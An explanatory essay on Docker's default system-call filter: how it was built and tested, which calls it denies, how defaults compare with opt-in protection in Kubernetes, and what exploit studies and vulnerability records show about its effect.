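# Default restriction profiles and the evidence on how shipped defaults shape security

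## What a default restriction profile is and what it takes to decide an outcome

A default restriction profile is the set of limits that software places on a program when the user has configured nothing. Docker, a widely used tool for running programs in isolated units called containers, ships with one. A program started through Docker with no security options cannot reboot the machine, set its clock or attach another disk to its file tree, even when it runs as the administrator inside its container. Docker's developers chose these limits, which apply unless someone removes them.

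A familiar claim in computer security is that shipped settings of this kind determine how secure systems are in practice, more than the controls users could switch on. Containers offer a fairly clean way to test this claim, because two related products made opposite choices about the same protection. Docker filters a container's requests to the operating system by default. Kubernetes, which many organisations use to run containers across large groups of machines, left the same filter off unless the operator turned it on.

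### Containers and the kernel they share

The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls memory, disks and network hardware and decides what each program may access. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, whereas a container is one or more ordinary processes that share the host machine's kernel and are given a restricted view of the system. In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018), Lin, Lei and colleagues identify this sharing as the critical risk, because if a process inside one container compromises the kernel, isolation fails for every container on that machine.

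A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as opening a file or creating a network socket. Sorting a list in memory needs no system call, but almost anything that affects the world outside the program needs one. So an attacker who has taken over a web server inside a container, and wants to get out, mostly has to look for a system call whose kernel code contains a bug. Docker counts more than 300 system calls. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* notes that many of them go unused for the entire lifetime of a process. An unused call does nothing for the program but is still open to the attacker, so it is an obvious one to block.

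Linux has several mechanisms for restricting a container, and setting the machine's clock is a good example for most of them.

Namespaces come first. A namespace gives a group of processes what looks like their own copy of some system-wide resource. With its own process-ID namespace, for instance, a container sees its own processes and none of its neighbours'. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including one for the clocks that count time since the machine started. None of the eight covers the date and time of day, so a container that managed to change the date would change it for everything on the machine. Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* lists the system time, along with the kernel and its modules, among the host resources that containers can still reach. (Docker also uses control groups, which cap a container's share of processor time and memory. They help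 against a container that hogs the machine, but they do not protect anyone's data.)

Unix systems traditionally let processes run by the superuser, or root, bypass every permission check that applied to other processes. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided the superuser's power into separate units called capabilities. One of them, CAP_SYS_TIME, permits setting the clock. Another lets a web server listen on a low-numbered network port without holding any other superuser power. Docker starts its containers with a reduced set that leaves out CAP_SYS_TIME, among others, so root in a container is a good deal weaker than root on the host. Some capabilities are much broader than others. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* says it could plausibly be called "the new root".

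Seccomp is the kernel feature that filters which system calls a process may make. A process, or the tool that launches it, gives the kernel a small filter program. The kernel runs this filter on the number and arguments of each system call, then carries out the call, returns an error or kills the process, depending on the result. Docker's default filter, for example, returns a permission error when a process tries to set the clock. Child processes inherit the filter. By design, the filter checks only the raw values of the arguments and cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory, because a program could change that memory between the check and the call. It can therefore refuse a whole type of call, but it cannot identify which file a program wants to open, because the file's name is stored in memory. The Linux kernel documentation accordingly describes filtering as a way to expose less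 of the kernel, and leaves rules about files and data to other mechanisms.

Mandatory access control, another of those mechanisms, is a set of rules that the kernel enforces and that a process cannot change for itself. Normally a file's owner can give anyone access to it. But if a mandatory rule forbids the web server to write to the system's configuration directory, the kernel blocks the write whatever the file's owner has allowed, even if the web server runs as root. The two common Linux implementations are AppArmor, which identifies files by their path, and SELinux, which uses labels attached to them.

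A privileged container runs with almost all the powers of the host and without the default filters, so it can, for example, set the machine's clock. In Kubernetes, a privileged container always runs without a system-call filter, and the user cannot add one. Legitimate uses are unusual; SecureFlag, a security-training company, gives the example of running Docker inside Docker.

These protections depend on each other, so loosening one can weaken another. Lin and colleagues warn that a generous set of Linux capabilities might disable a strict seccomp filter. For example, the manual lists suspending the seccomp protection of a traced process among the many things CAP_SYS_ADMIN permits. A user who adds a single capability to make a program work may well not realize that it can weaken the rest of the profile.

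### Opt-in, opt-out and enforced protection

An opt-in protection is off until somebody turns it on, an opt-out protection is on until somebody turns it off, and an enforced protection is on and the user cannot turn it off.

Docker has opt-in, opt-out and enforced restrictions. The Docker daemon, the background service that starts containers, runs with root privileges unless the user opts in to Rootless mode. Another opt-in feature, supported since version 1.10, maps the root user inside a container to an ordinary account outside it. The system-call filter is opt-out and applies to every container unless the user names a different profile or passes "unconfined". Docker enforces encryption of the daemon's remote interface, so a daemon configured to take commands over unencrypted HTTP will not start.

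Kubernetes users choose the filter with a field in the security context, the optional part of a configuration file that sets a container's privileges. The value RuntimeDefault applies the default filter of the software that runs the containers, and Unconfined applies no filter.

The three terms describe the choices open to the person who starts the program. For the program, and for an attacker who has taken it over, an opt-out filter is as binding as an enforced one, because a process cannot ordinarily remove a filter once it is applied. Docker's filter and the one a Kubernetes operator could request do much the same thing once they are running, but only Docker's is applied when nobody asks for it.

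### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The idea that a system's untouched state should be the safe one goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The second of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Under this principle, a program starts with no access, and the protection scheme lists the conditions that grant it. The alternative is to start with full access and list what to refuse.

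Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will fail to consider some objects properly, and it is safer if those objects are closed. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices because something stops working. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let somebody in, and this may go unnoticed in normal use. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

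Docker's filter is built to follow the principle, since it refuses every system call not on its list of allowed calls. It will also refuse any call that kernel developers add later until someone puts it on the list.

But this argument is about designers' oversights and does not predict what users will do. A filter can follow the rule internally and still protect nobody if it ships switched off and nobody switches it on. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed the user's part in their eighth principle, psychological acceptability, where they called for interfaces easy enough that people apply protection "routinely and automatically". They left open whether people do so and how much that depends on the starting position. Answering those questions requires measuring a few quantities.

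### When a default decides the outcome

Let *r* be retention, the share of deployments (running installations of the software) that keep a shipped default. Let *b* be the share of relevant attacks that the profile stops where it is in place. Let *a* be the share of deployments that would switch the same protection on if it came switched off. Then, roughly:

- an opt-out default stops *r* × *b* of the attacks;
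- an opt-in control stops *a* × *b*;
- the default's own contribution is the difference, (*r* − *a*) × *b*.

The claim about defaults can therefore fail in two ways. If *b* is close to zero, people keep the setting but it does almost nothing. If *a* is about as large as *r*, operators protect themselves anyway, so the shipped setting hardly matters. Enforcing a protection sets *r* to 1, at least among people who keep using the product.

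A mediocre filter that is on by default can stop more attacks than an excellent one that users must turn on. Suppose 1,000 deployments each face one attack, and a filter stops 40% of the attacks it faces. If the filter ships switched on and 90% of deployments keep it on, it stops 360 attacks. If it ships switched off and 10% turn it on, it stops 40, which is 320 fewer. At the same 10% rate, a perfect filter that shipped switched off would stop only 100.

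The quantities also trade off against each other. A stricter profile stops more attacks but breaks more programs, and users whose programs break look for a way to turn it off. In the 1975 argument, a refusal is safe because users notice it quickly, but noticing it also gives them a reason to disable the whole profile. If a stricter filter in the same invented setting would stop 60% of attacks where it runs, but only half of the deployments keep it, it stops 300 attacks overall, fewer than the looser one. Docker describes its own filter as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility", which reads like a choice to give up some *b* for more *r*.

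All of this arithmetic assumes that attacks fall evenly on those who keep the default and those who remove it, which may well be false. The people who remove a default may be the most exposed. Docker notes that most containers do not need real root powers, and the exception it gives for managing the network is a container built to act as a router or firewall. Such a container handles other machines' traffic, so it is a more attractive target than most. In the original invented example, if the 100 deployments that removed the filter draw half of all attacks, the default stops 200 attacks instead of 360. If the 100 cautious operators who would have opted in also draw 300 of the attacks, the opt-in version stops 120. The default's contribution then falls from 320 to 80, although *r*, *a* and *b* have not changed.

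The simple formula could also understate what the default does, because a developer who turns the filter off on a laptop to track down a bug may be exposed to almost nobody.

In some attacks, the attacker chooses the container's settings, so it doesn't matter how many users keep the defaults. Docker warns that if a web server creates containers on request and does not check its inputs carefully, a malicious user can pass crafted parameters that make Docker create arbitrary containers.

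Researchers can measure *b* directly by running real exploits against containers in their default configuration, as Lin and colleagues did, or by checking which known vulnerabilities the profile would have blocked. Either way, the result depends on which attacks count as relevant, and a public collection of exploits may not resemble what attackers use. It also depends on which other protections are switched on. Docker's filter stops a container from setting the clock, but the container also lacks the Linux capability it would need to do so. The filter therefore adds protection only against attacks that the other layers let through.

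Surveys of deployed configurations are the natural evidence for *r* and *a*. Retention, *r*, has to be measured in a product that ships with the protection on, and *a* in one that ships with it off. Docker and Kubernetes are such a pair, but different people run them, which could explain some of the gap between *r* and *a*. Studying an existing product whose vendor changed the default avoids much of this problem, because the users stay mostly the same. Behavioural experiments go further by assigning the default at random, but usually in settings very different from server administration. None of these methods shows where attacks occur, which requires incident data or measurements of which deployments outsiders can reach.

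## How Docker's default system-call filter was built and what it denies

Docker's filter is defined in one text file, which Docker first shipped in February 2016 and has edited ever since. The file determines which system calls the filter refuses, and therefore what share of attacks it can stop. How many users keep the filter on depends largely on which programs those refusals break.

### The rules in the file

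Docker's *profiles/seccomp/default.json* opens with a default action: return error number 1, which programs usually display as "Operation not permitted". Almost every later rule is an exception to this one. The longest exception is a plain list of about 350 calls that any container may make with any arguments, including the calls for reading files, starting programs and sending data over a network. (The list is that long partly because it covers several kinds of processor. It has both chown and chown32, for instance.)

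Other exceptions depend on a call's arguments. A program may create a socket unless the first argument is 40, the number for sockets that connect a virtual machine to its host. Docker added a second forbidden type in 2026. The filter allows the personality call, which makes Linux behave like a different or older system, only with one of five listed values.

The rule for clone, the call that starts a new process or thread, is more elaborate. One of its arguments is a number, *flags*, in which each binary digit switches an option on or off. Seven of those digits request new namespaces. The filter holds a second number, 2114060288, that has ones in exactly those seven places, and it allows the call only if

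*flags* AND 2114060288 = 0,

which means that none of the seven digits is on. A container can therefore start ordinary processes but cannot use clone to create namespaces. A newer call, clone3, does the same job but takes its flags from a structure in the program's memory, where a seccomp filter cannot look. So the filter refuses clone3 altogether, with error 38, "function not implemented", instead of the usual error. A program that gets error 38 will normally behave as if the kernel were too old for clone3 and use clone, which the filter can check.

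The remaining conditions concern the container and its host. Only containers with CAP_SYS_BOOT may call reboot. Any container may call ptrace, which lets one process watch and control another, but only on Linux 4.8 or later, because Docker considered it a way around seccomp on older kernels. According to pkg.go.dev's *seccomp* (2025), the reference documentation for this code, Docker generates the filter from the container's Linux capabilities and the host's processor and kernel version. Two containers on the same machine can therefore have different default filters if the user has given one of them an extra capability.

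### One call through three layers

The mount call attaches a disk or other file system to the directory tree. A container that could mount the host's disk could read and change the host's files. In *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers*, Jessie Frazelle, who added the filter to Docker, uses this call to show how Docker's protections overlap.

When an attacker running as root in a default container calls mount, the filter checks the call first. It allows mount only for containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which this one lacks, so the default action applies and the call fails before any of the kernel's mounting code runs. If the user had switched the filter off, the kernel's own check for CAP_SYS_ADMIN would return the same error. Even if the process had that capability, Docker's default AppArmor profile would still block the mount on hosts that run AppArmor.

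Frazelle argues that with several layers, an attacker who finds a vulnerability in one still needs a vulnerability in the next. That seems right for bugs but is less true of changes that users make, because two of the three layers are linked. Adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN to a container satisfies the kernel's own check and also makes Docker put mount on that container's list of allowed calls, so one option removes both layers.

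Justin Cormack, another Docker developer, mentions in a note on a code change that he had deliberately aligned the filter with the capabilities. Otherwise, a user could grant a capability and the filter could still block the call with the same uninformative error as before. The note deals with the chown calls, which change a file's owner. The filter had allowed one variant of chown that Docker needed while starting a container, but some tests failed on Arm processors, which used a different variant. Cormack decided to allow every variant and rely on the capability check to refuse unauthorized calls.

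### How many calls it denies

Docker's documentation has long given the number of disabled system calls as "around 44" out of more than 300. The figure goes back to an early edit, Docker's *Update seccomp.md*. Aqua Security's *New Docker security features and what they mean*, a vendor blog post about Docker 1.10, gives the same number, out of 313 calls on 64-bit Linux.

A comparison of the 2024 version of the file with the call table for 64-bit x86 machines shows that a container with Docker's default capabilities cannot make about 67 of roughly 370 calls at all. That is 18%, compared with 14% in Aqua Security's count.

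Most of the gap comes from the growth of the kernel, since 15 of the 67 denied calls did not exist in 2016. Six of these, such as fsopen and move_mount, split the work of mount into smaller steps, so a filter that denied only mount would have left another way to do the same thing. Docker's profile lists the calls it allows, so the new ones were denied at first, and Docker later allowed them only for containers with CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The other eight calls in the gap are harder to account for, but six of the denied entries are numbers that Linux reserves for calls it does not implement, and someone counting in 2016 could reasonably have left those out.

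Docker also publishes a table of 55 significant blocked calls, which it says is not a complete list, but this does not match the file either. The table includes clock_adjtime, which can adjust the system clock, but the 2024 file allows it in every container, so only the missing CAP_SYS_TIME prevents its misuse. The table also includes two calls for reading and writing another process's memory, which the file allows on kernel 4.8 or later. Calls like clone and socket are listed as blocked, although the filter refuses them only with certain arguments.

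An administrator who relied on the documentation would therefore get some details wrong but the general picture right. The filter allows more than four in five system calls, which fits Docker's description of it as "moderately protective".

### Why Docker denies these calls

Docker gives a reason for each of the 55 entries, and most of the reasons are of three kinds.

A few of the denied calls are obsolete. Linux removed nfsservctl in version 3.1, and uselib belongs to an old way of loading shared libraries. Denying such calls breaks almost nothing, but it often adds little security, since an attacker cannot exploit code that the kernel no longer contains.

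Other calls act on something that all containers on the machine share, such as the clock or the kernel keyring. The keyring stores passwords and encryption keys, and Linux does not give each container its own. Calls that load kernel modules, start a different kernel (kexec_load), reboot the machine, or switch swap space on or off also affect every container.

Docker blocks other calls because the kernel code behind them has a record of security problems, has had little testing or can reveal too much about the host. Docker says that open_by_handle_at caused an old container breakout, and that personality is poorly tested, though not dangerous in itself. The call perf_event_open, which measures performance, could leak a lot of information about the host. Docker also blocks the three calls of io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing files and network connections, because of vulnerabilities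 that let programs break out of containers.

Much of the filter overlaps with the capabilities that Docker withholds. In its reasons for 35 of the 55 entries, Docker notes that a missing capability already restricts the same call. Seven of the other 20 are old calls that hardly anyone uses. For the remaining 13, which include the keyring calls, io_uring and perf_event_open, Docker names no capability that also restricts the call.

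User namespaces belong with these 13. Creating most kinds of namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, but any process can normally create a user namespace and count as root inside it. This gives it access to parts of the kernel that ordinary processes cannot reach. In a default container, the filter stops a process from creating a user namespace, but the capability check does not.

The filter can still help when a capability check would have stopped the call anyway. It acts before the kernel runs the code for that call, so an attacker can't reach a bug in that code or in its capability check. But a test of what the filter adds should concentrate on the short list of calls that capability checks would not stop, plus user namespaces. The total number of denied calls, whether 44 or 67, is a fairly poor measure of what the filter adds.

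### Writing the profile and testing it

Frazelle (2015) made the filter a default with a small change, *set default seccomp profile*, which she committed on 18 December 2015. It added a check to the code that creates a container, so that Docker's profile is used when the user has not named one. Docker's release plan, *Engine 1.10.0* (2015), set a freeze for 14 January 2016 and publication for 4 February, and described the work as initial support for a larger design of security profiles.

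Docker (2016) announced the release on schedule and said in the announcement that it had aimed for a usable default that was not too restrictive. SiliconANGLE's *Docker 1.10 doubles down on container security* (2016) presented the profile as an answer to security concerns about containers that dated from when businesses first took an interest in them.

At first the default filter did not apply on every system, because it needed a recent version of a supporting library. Docker listed only Debian 9, Ubuntu 15.10 and Fedora 22 as ready for it. Users of Ubuntu 14.04 and older Debian releases had to download a special build of Docker, and users of other distributions could not use the filter. An administrator who upgraded to Docker 1.10 in 2016 and changed no settings could therefore still have run containers without it. Even now the filter works only if the host's kernel includes seccomp support.

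Frazelle's main worry was breaking people's software. Docker already had many users, and a filter that made their containers fail overnight would have been a public embarrassment. She says she lost sleep over this for weeks and tested the profile against every Dockerfile on GitHub. A Dockerfile is the text file of instructions from which Docker builds a container's contents. She ran each one under strace, a tool that records a program's system calls, and wrote a small program, strace2elastic, to collect every permission error in a searchable database.

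In January, a month before the release, Frazelle also asked readers of *How to use the new Docker Seccomp profiles* (2016) to try the development version and report any container that had stopped working.

She says the release went well, but she was recalling it two years later and does not say how many Dockerfiles she ran or how many produced errors. Such a test also catches only the calls a program makes during the test, so a database that needs a forbidden call for monthly maintenance would have passed. Still, testing on other people's software at this scale was unusually thorough for a change to a widely used default, and it probably did much to keep users from switching the filter off.

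### One policy for every program

The January post also shows how difficult the alternative would have been. To make a filter for a container that ran the Chrome browser, Frazelle used the browser under strace for a whole day, then had a script turn the recorded calls into a list of permissions. Chrome would not start with the resulting filter, and the error message, "Bad NaCl helper startup ack (0 bytes)", did not indicate which call was missing.

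Because she knew that Chrome builds its own sandbox out of namespaces, she guessed that it needed unshare and setns. By guessing further, she found that it also needed setgid and the calls a process uses to exit. In all, the trace and the script had missed six calls. She wrote, "Obviously noone else is going to do this", and gave that as the reason the default profile mattered.

With a shared default, a few specialists do this work once and everyone who installs the software benefits, including people who have never heard of system calls. The price is a looser filter. Call the set of system calls that program *i* needs *S*ᵢ. A filter written for that program alone can allow *S*ᵢ and nothing else. A filter for *n* programs has to allow

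*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₙ,

that is, every call that at least one of them needs. If a single popular program uses a risky call, the vendor must either allow the call to everybody or break that program. Better engineering cannot remove this limit, though the vendor can choose which programs it is prepared to break.

Docker's filter cannot read system-call arguments stored in memory, and this undermined an attempt to block obsolete kinds of socket. Moby's *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile*, a change to the open-source project behind Docker, would have allowed only five common kinds, on the grounds that the others were less likely to have been properly audited. But Docker also lets containers run 32-bit programs, which can create sockets through an older call, socketcall, that keeps its arguments in memory. An attacker could have used that call to get around the block.

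Cormack withdrew the change in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* and suggested that anyone who wanted the restriction write a profile that blocks all 32-bit calls. The need to support 32-bit programs had in effect limited how strict the default could be for everyone. When Docker (2026) blocked socketcall outright in one release, many 32-bit programs lost their network connections, and the next release allowed the call again.

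Docker has made the profile stricter at other times and accepted that some programs would break. An earlier version allowed every container to use the io_uring calls, but the 2024 version does not. That year a user of Docker 25 complained, in *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, that the default blocked io_uring but still allowed an older family of input and output calls.

The list of permitted calls also needs updating whenever the kernel gains a call that ordinary programs start to use. In early 2016 Docker's developers added copy_file_range, a new call for copying files, but left out userfaultfd, which programs need mainly to move running processes between machines.

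### Overriding the filter

A user can replace the default profile for one container by passing `--security-opt seccomp=` followed by the name of their own profile file. Setting the same option to `unconfined` removes the filter but leaves the capability limits and AppArmor in place. Docker illustrates this with a command that creates a user namespace and becomes root inside it. An administrator can replace the default profile for the whole machine in the daemon's configuration file. Docker advises against changing the default profile.

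The `--privileged` flag goes much further. According to Docker's command-line reference, it enables every Linux capability, disables the default seccomp and AppArmor profiles and the SELinux label, gives access to all the host's devices, and makes two normally read-only sets of kernel controls writable.

These options differ a lot in how much work they take. When a program fails because it needs one forbidden call, the careful fix is to identify the call, copy a profile of several hundred names, add one more and keep the copy up to date as Docker changes the original. The other fix is to remove the filter, which takes one word. The error message does not help the user choose, because the filter and the capability check both return "Operation not permitted". A user who removes the filter and sees the same error may well try `--privileged` next. That works, but it also removes many protections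 unrelated to the problem.

### The dispute with gVisor

In 2018 Google released gVisor, a sandbox that puts a separate kernel between the container and the host's kernel. gVisor intercepts a program's system calls and handles them itself, so the program does not call the host's kernel directly. Its developers justified the design partly by criticising filters. gVisor's documentation says that rules like seccomp's work very well if they can make the exposed surface small enough, but that it is "extremely difficult (if not impossible)" to define a reliable policy for arbitrary, previously unseen programs.

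Frazelle quoted this passage and replied that she had already created a policy for unknown programs. It was Docker's profile, which she said had been in use for two years and had broken very little when it was released. She also objected that gVisor would be slower and harder to debug, and said she had seen no report showing that it was more secure. She later cited research by James Bottomley which found that gVisor used more system calls than a standard Docker container.

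Frazelle and gVisor's developers mean different things by a policy. Frazelle had shown that most programs can run without trouble under a single filter, which many people doubted at the time. gVisor's developers wanted a filter tight enough to serve as the main barrier, and the hours of guesswork Frazelle spent on Chrome support their case. They now argue in gVisor's documentation that a useful filter has to match the particular program, and that a generic one must leave all or most of the kernel exposed. That is hard to dispute for Docker's default, which allows more than 80% of calls. But the percentage doesn't determine how much the filter protects, because kernel bugs are not spread evenly over the calls and Docker chose which ones to block partly by their record.

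Neither side expected users to write policies. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a gVisor supporter called prattmic said that writing a policy was difficult and time-consuming, and that keeping it current was a further burden. gVisor was meant to be secure with almost no configuration. But Docker users have to install gVisor and select it, and otherwise they get Docker's filter.

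## Exploit tests of Docker's defaults and the vulnerability record

Lin and colleagues tested how many attacks Docker's default settings stop. They used 88 exploits, which are programs or crafted inputs that take advantage of a known flaw, and ran each one on ordinary Linux and again under Docker's defaults.

### Eighty-eight exploits in default containers

Lin and colleagues took their exploits from Exploit-db, a public archive of attack code. On 20 October 2017 they collected the latest 100 Linux exploits in each of its four categories, all from 2016 and 2017. They then removed those that would probably fail in a container for reasons unrelated to security, which left 223 of the 400. For example, they removed attacks on web browsers because containers mostly run background services.

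Another 41 failed even on ordinary Linux, in some cases because the vulnerable version of the program was no longer available. Many of the rest were near copies, such as entries that made the same attack on web applications through different addresses. The researchers kept one exploit from each group of near copies, but kept every exploit that raises the attacker's privileges. They ran the remaining 88 by hand with Docker 17.09.1.

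To test attacks on ordinary programs, they ran the vulnerable program in a container and attacked it from outside. To test attacks on the kernel, they started inside the container, as an intruder who had already broken in would. When an exploit worked on several Linux distributions, they chose the one that supported the most of Docker's protections, so the results apply to a host where the defaults are about as complete as they could be.

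Fifty of the 88 exploits, or 56.82%, still worked. The table divides them by purpose and target. (One exploit served two purposes, so the middle column adds up to one more than its total.)

| Purpose of the exploit | Worked against programs in the container | Worked against the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing information | 5 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| Taking remote control | 31 of 31 | none tested |
| Denial of service | 9 of 9 | 2 of 6 |
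| Privilege escalation | 0 of 7 | 4 of 30 |
| All purposes | 44 of 51 | 6 of 37 |

Apart from the seven attempts at privilege escalation, every attack on a program inside a container succeeded. This does not mean the filter failed, because an attack can use the same system calls as normal operation. In an SQL injection, for example, the attacker tricks a web application into sending its database a harmful query. The application reads from one network connection and writes to another, as it does for any query, so a system call filter cannot distinguish the harmful query from ordinary ones. In such cases, the container is meant to confine the damage.

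The 56.82% also depends heavily on which exploits went into the sample. Of the 223 exploits, 132 targeted web applications, compared with only 29 of the 88. If the researchers had kept all the near copies, the percentage would presumably have been higher, even though Docker's protection would have been the same. I would not use the percentage to estimate *b*, the share of relevant attacks that the profile stops.

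However, the denial-of-service row shows a gap in the defaults, because Docker doesn't limit a container's memory or processor time unless the user asks it to. When the researchers set limits, five of the nine attacks that had worked against servers and libraries failed.

### What stopped the escalation attempts

The 37 privilege-escalation exploits test whether someone who controls a program can gain full root powers on the host. Four succeeded from a default container, so the defaults stopped 33, or 89%.

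The paper's abstract gives a different number, 11, for the exploits that break isolation. That count includes seven that Docker's default stopped because they needed CAP_NET_ADMIN, the Linux capability for configuring networks. Lin and colleagues counted these seven because they think operators are likely to grant the capability in practice. That may be right, but they did not measure how many people keep the default. Granting CAP_NET_ADMIN lowers the share of exploits stopped from 89% to 70%, which is a lot for one option.

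Most of the failures came from the limits on Linux capabilities. Some exploits could not start because the vulnerable kernel function requires a capability that the container lacks. Others ran to completion but gained fewer privileges than they would have on the host. Linux then defined 38 capabilities, and root on the host had all of them, but an attacker who became root in a default container got only 14. Lin and colleagues count this as a failed attack because the host stays out of reach, although the attacker might still get at the data in the container.

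Capabilities, the system-call filter and mandatory access control together stopped 32 of the 37 exploits. Namespaces and control groups stopped eight, and another layer would have stopped all but one of those. The exception was an attack through a USB music device that was not visible inside the container.

Judging by the paper's account of each exploit, the filter blocked a system call that 11 of them needed (not the same 11 as in the abstract). Five needed mount, two needed ptrace, two needed bpf, which loads small programs into the kernel, and two needed keyctl, which manages the kernel keyring. Some other layer also blocked each of these except the two that needed keyctl. On this evidence, removing only the filter would have let through two more of the 37 exploits.

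That probably understates the filter's effect. A process that is root in its own user namespace can hold CAP_NET_ADMIN over its own network namespace, and only the filter stops a default container from creating a user namespace. Without the filter, some of the seven network exploits might have worked even if the operator had granted no extra capabilities, so the filter may have been essential in as many as nine cases. The paper gives no total for containers with only the filter removed, which a comparison with Kubernetes would need.

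The percentages also partly reflect how many people had published exploit code for each flaw, because four of the seven network exploits use the same flaw and five other exploits share another.

The four exploits that succeeded used calls that ordinary programs need. One misused setsockopt, the routine call for adjusting a network connection. Lin and colleagues noticed that these four and the seven network exploits all ended by calling the same kernel function, which assigns new privileges to a process. They added fewer than ten lines to it to stop a process in a container from gaining more privileges than it was entitled to. All 11 exploits then failed, with negligible loss of speed. This change, invisible to users, was more effective against these exploits than the whole default profile, though the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could get around the check by changing the kernel's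 records directly.

### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at the same scale with a current version of Docker. Smaller and more indirect tests have had broadly similar results.

*Lic-Sec* (2020) evaluates Docker-sec, a tool that monitors a running container and writes an AppArmor profile for it. Most attacks on applications succeeded even with the tailored profile. One exception was an attack on PHPMailer, a library that websites use to send email. It worked under Docker's default but failed under the tailored profile, which had removed permissions that the attack needed and the program did not use. Attacks on the kernel failed more often, mainly because Docker-sec also removed capabilities.

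The cloud security survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) describes two further approaches. SecQuant analyses the code of exploits to find which system calls they need, then checks whether a container can make them. By this measure, runtimes designed for stronger isolation were 4.2 to 7.5 times more secure than the default ones. Frazelle found this kind of evidence missing in her dispute with gVisor's developers. However, the result covers such runtimes as a group, and it measures exposure, not successful attacks. The other approach looks at the order in which a program makes its calls. Its developers extracted 471 patterns from 106 exploit programs and found that the patterns could stop 60% to 86% of the exploits that got past filters written for individual containers. Even those filters let many exploits through, because the exploits use calls that the program itself needs.

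Tests of single vulnerabilities show more clearly what the filter adds. CrowdStrike's *DirtyCred* reports an attempt to exploit CVE-2021-4154, a memory error in the kernel. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.) The attempt failed because the exploit needs the calls unshare and fsconfig, and Docker's default filter refuses both. Frazelle wrote the profile before Linux had fsconfig, but the rule of refusing unlisted calls blocked it anyway, as Saltzer and Schroeder predicted such a rule would.

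Red Hat's *fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back* takes the opposite approach and switches protections off one after another. It tests Fragnesia, a 2026 kernel exploit, on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. With a root user, a privileged container and no system-call filter, the exploit could create user namespaces and got further than it had under any tighter setting. SELinux then blocked a later step, and the exploit failed. Red Hat sells OpenShift and has an interest in this result, but it fits the earlier ones in that removing the filter gave the exploit access to user namespaces and another layer happened to stop it.

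### Docker's list of non-events

Docker also publishes a page of "security non-events", which lists flaws that its defaults are supposed to have made harmless to anyone who ran a container without extra capabilities or `--privileged`. Frazelle (2017) mentions compiling the page in *Container Hardening*, a message to a mailing list for kernel developers.

The page lists 24 distinct flaws as mitigated and three as not mitigated. That would make *b* 89%, the same as in the escalation test, but the match is a coincidence. Docker describes the page as "not even remotely complete", and it lists bugs that the developers happened to notice. Nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many kernel flaws they looked at. Docker adds that the defaults probably stop unknown bugs just as well as known ones, but that claim still needs to be tested.

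Fourteen of the 24 flaws became dangerous because Linux began to let ordinary users create user namespaces, and the page credits the filter with stopping them. Ten of the 14 date from 2013 and 2014, before Docker shipped the filter, so it couldn't have protected containers from them at the time. For those ten, the page's claim that containers were never vulnerable, even before the kernel developers fixed the bugs, is better read as a statement about what the present profile would have done. The profile's developers also knew about many of these flaws when they chose which calls to refuse. A filter will do well against flaws that helped to shape it, so the exploits of 2016 and 2017 are a fairer test.

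The list includes CVE-2016-3134 twice, once among the flaws that the ban on new user namespaces stops and once among those that the missing CAP_NET_ADMIN stops. This supports the suspicion that blocking the network exploits in the 2018 test depended on the filter as well as the missing capability.

Docker lists three flaws as not mitigated. Two are in the kernel's handling of certain hardware interrupts, and containers were vulnerable to them because the filter allowed modify_ldt, an obscure system call for managing memory segments. The third is Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), which let ordinary users write to memory that should have been read-only. Frazelle pointed out in February 2017 that the default filter had not blocked Dirty COW and that it belonged on the list.

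Yet five exploits in the 2018 test used Dirty COW, and all five failed in the container. They worked by altering files connected with the root account, and from inside a container they could alter only the container's own copies. Another exploit of the same flaw could target something else, so Docker's more pessimistic entry is safer to rely on. Likewise, any "blocked" result in a test of this sort shows only that a particular exploit failed.

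Two entries under "mitigated" no longer hold, and may never have held. The page says that Docker disables ptrace in three ways, with AppArmor, the filter and a withheld capability. But the filter now allows ptrace on Linux 4.8 or later. Docker's *release notes* for version 29.10.1 (2026) treat it as a bug that the AppArmor profile had stopped processes in one container from tracing each other on some hosts. The ptrace flaw on the list dates from 2014 and should not affect Linux 4.8 or later, but Docker's defaults would give less protection against a new ptrace flaw than the page suggests.

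The page also says that Docker disables setuid programs, which run with their owner's privileges no matter who starts them. But these programs evidently do work in containers with the default profiles, because Docker warns in its account of a 2026 flaw that an attacker in such a container could become root there by corrupting them.

### Copy Fail

That 2026 flaw was Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which researchers at the security company Theori disclosed on 29 April. According to Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), it arose from three kernel changes, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each reasonable by itself. It affected practically every major distribution since 2017, and a working exploit was public from the start.

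The flaw allowed an ordinary user to alter the page cache, the copies of files that the kernel keeps in memory. All containers on a machine share this cache with the host, so an attacker in one container could change what the others read. The attacker needed an AF_ALG socket, which programs use to ask the kernel to encrypt data. Docker's defaults allowed these sockets, and the attack needed no extra capability.

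The filter let this socket through because Docker had listed the socket types to refuse instead of those to allow. Nobody had thought AF_ALG was dangerous, so nobody had excluded it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions because of this kind of oversight. Cormack's withdrawn limit on socket types would probably have blocked the direct route years earlier.

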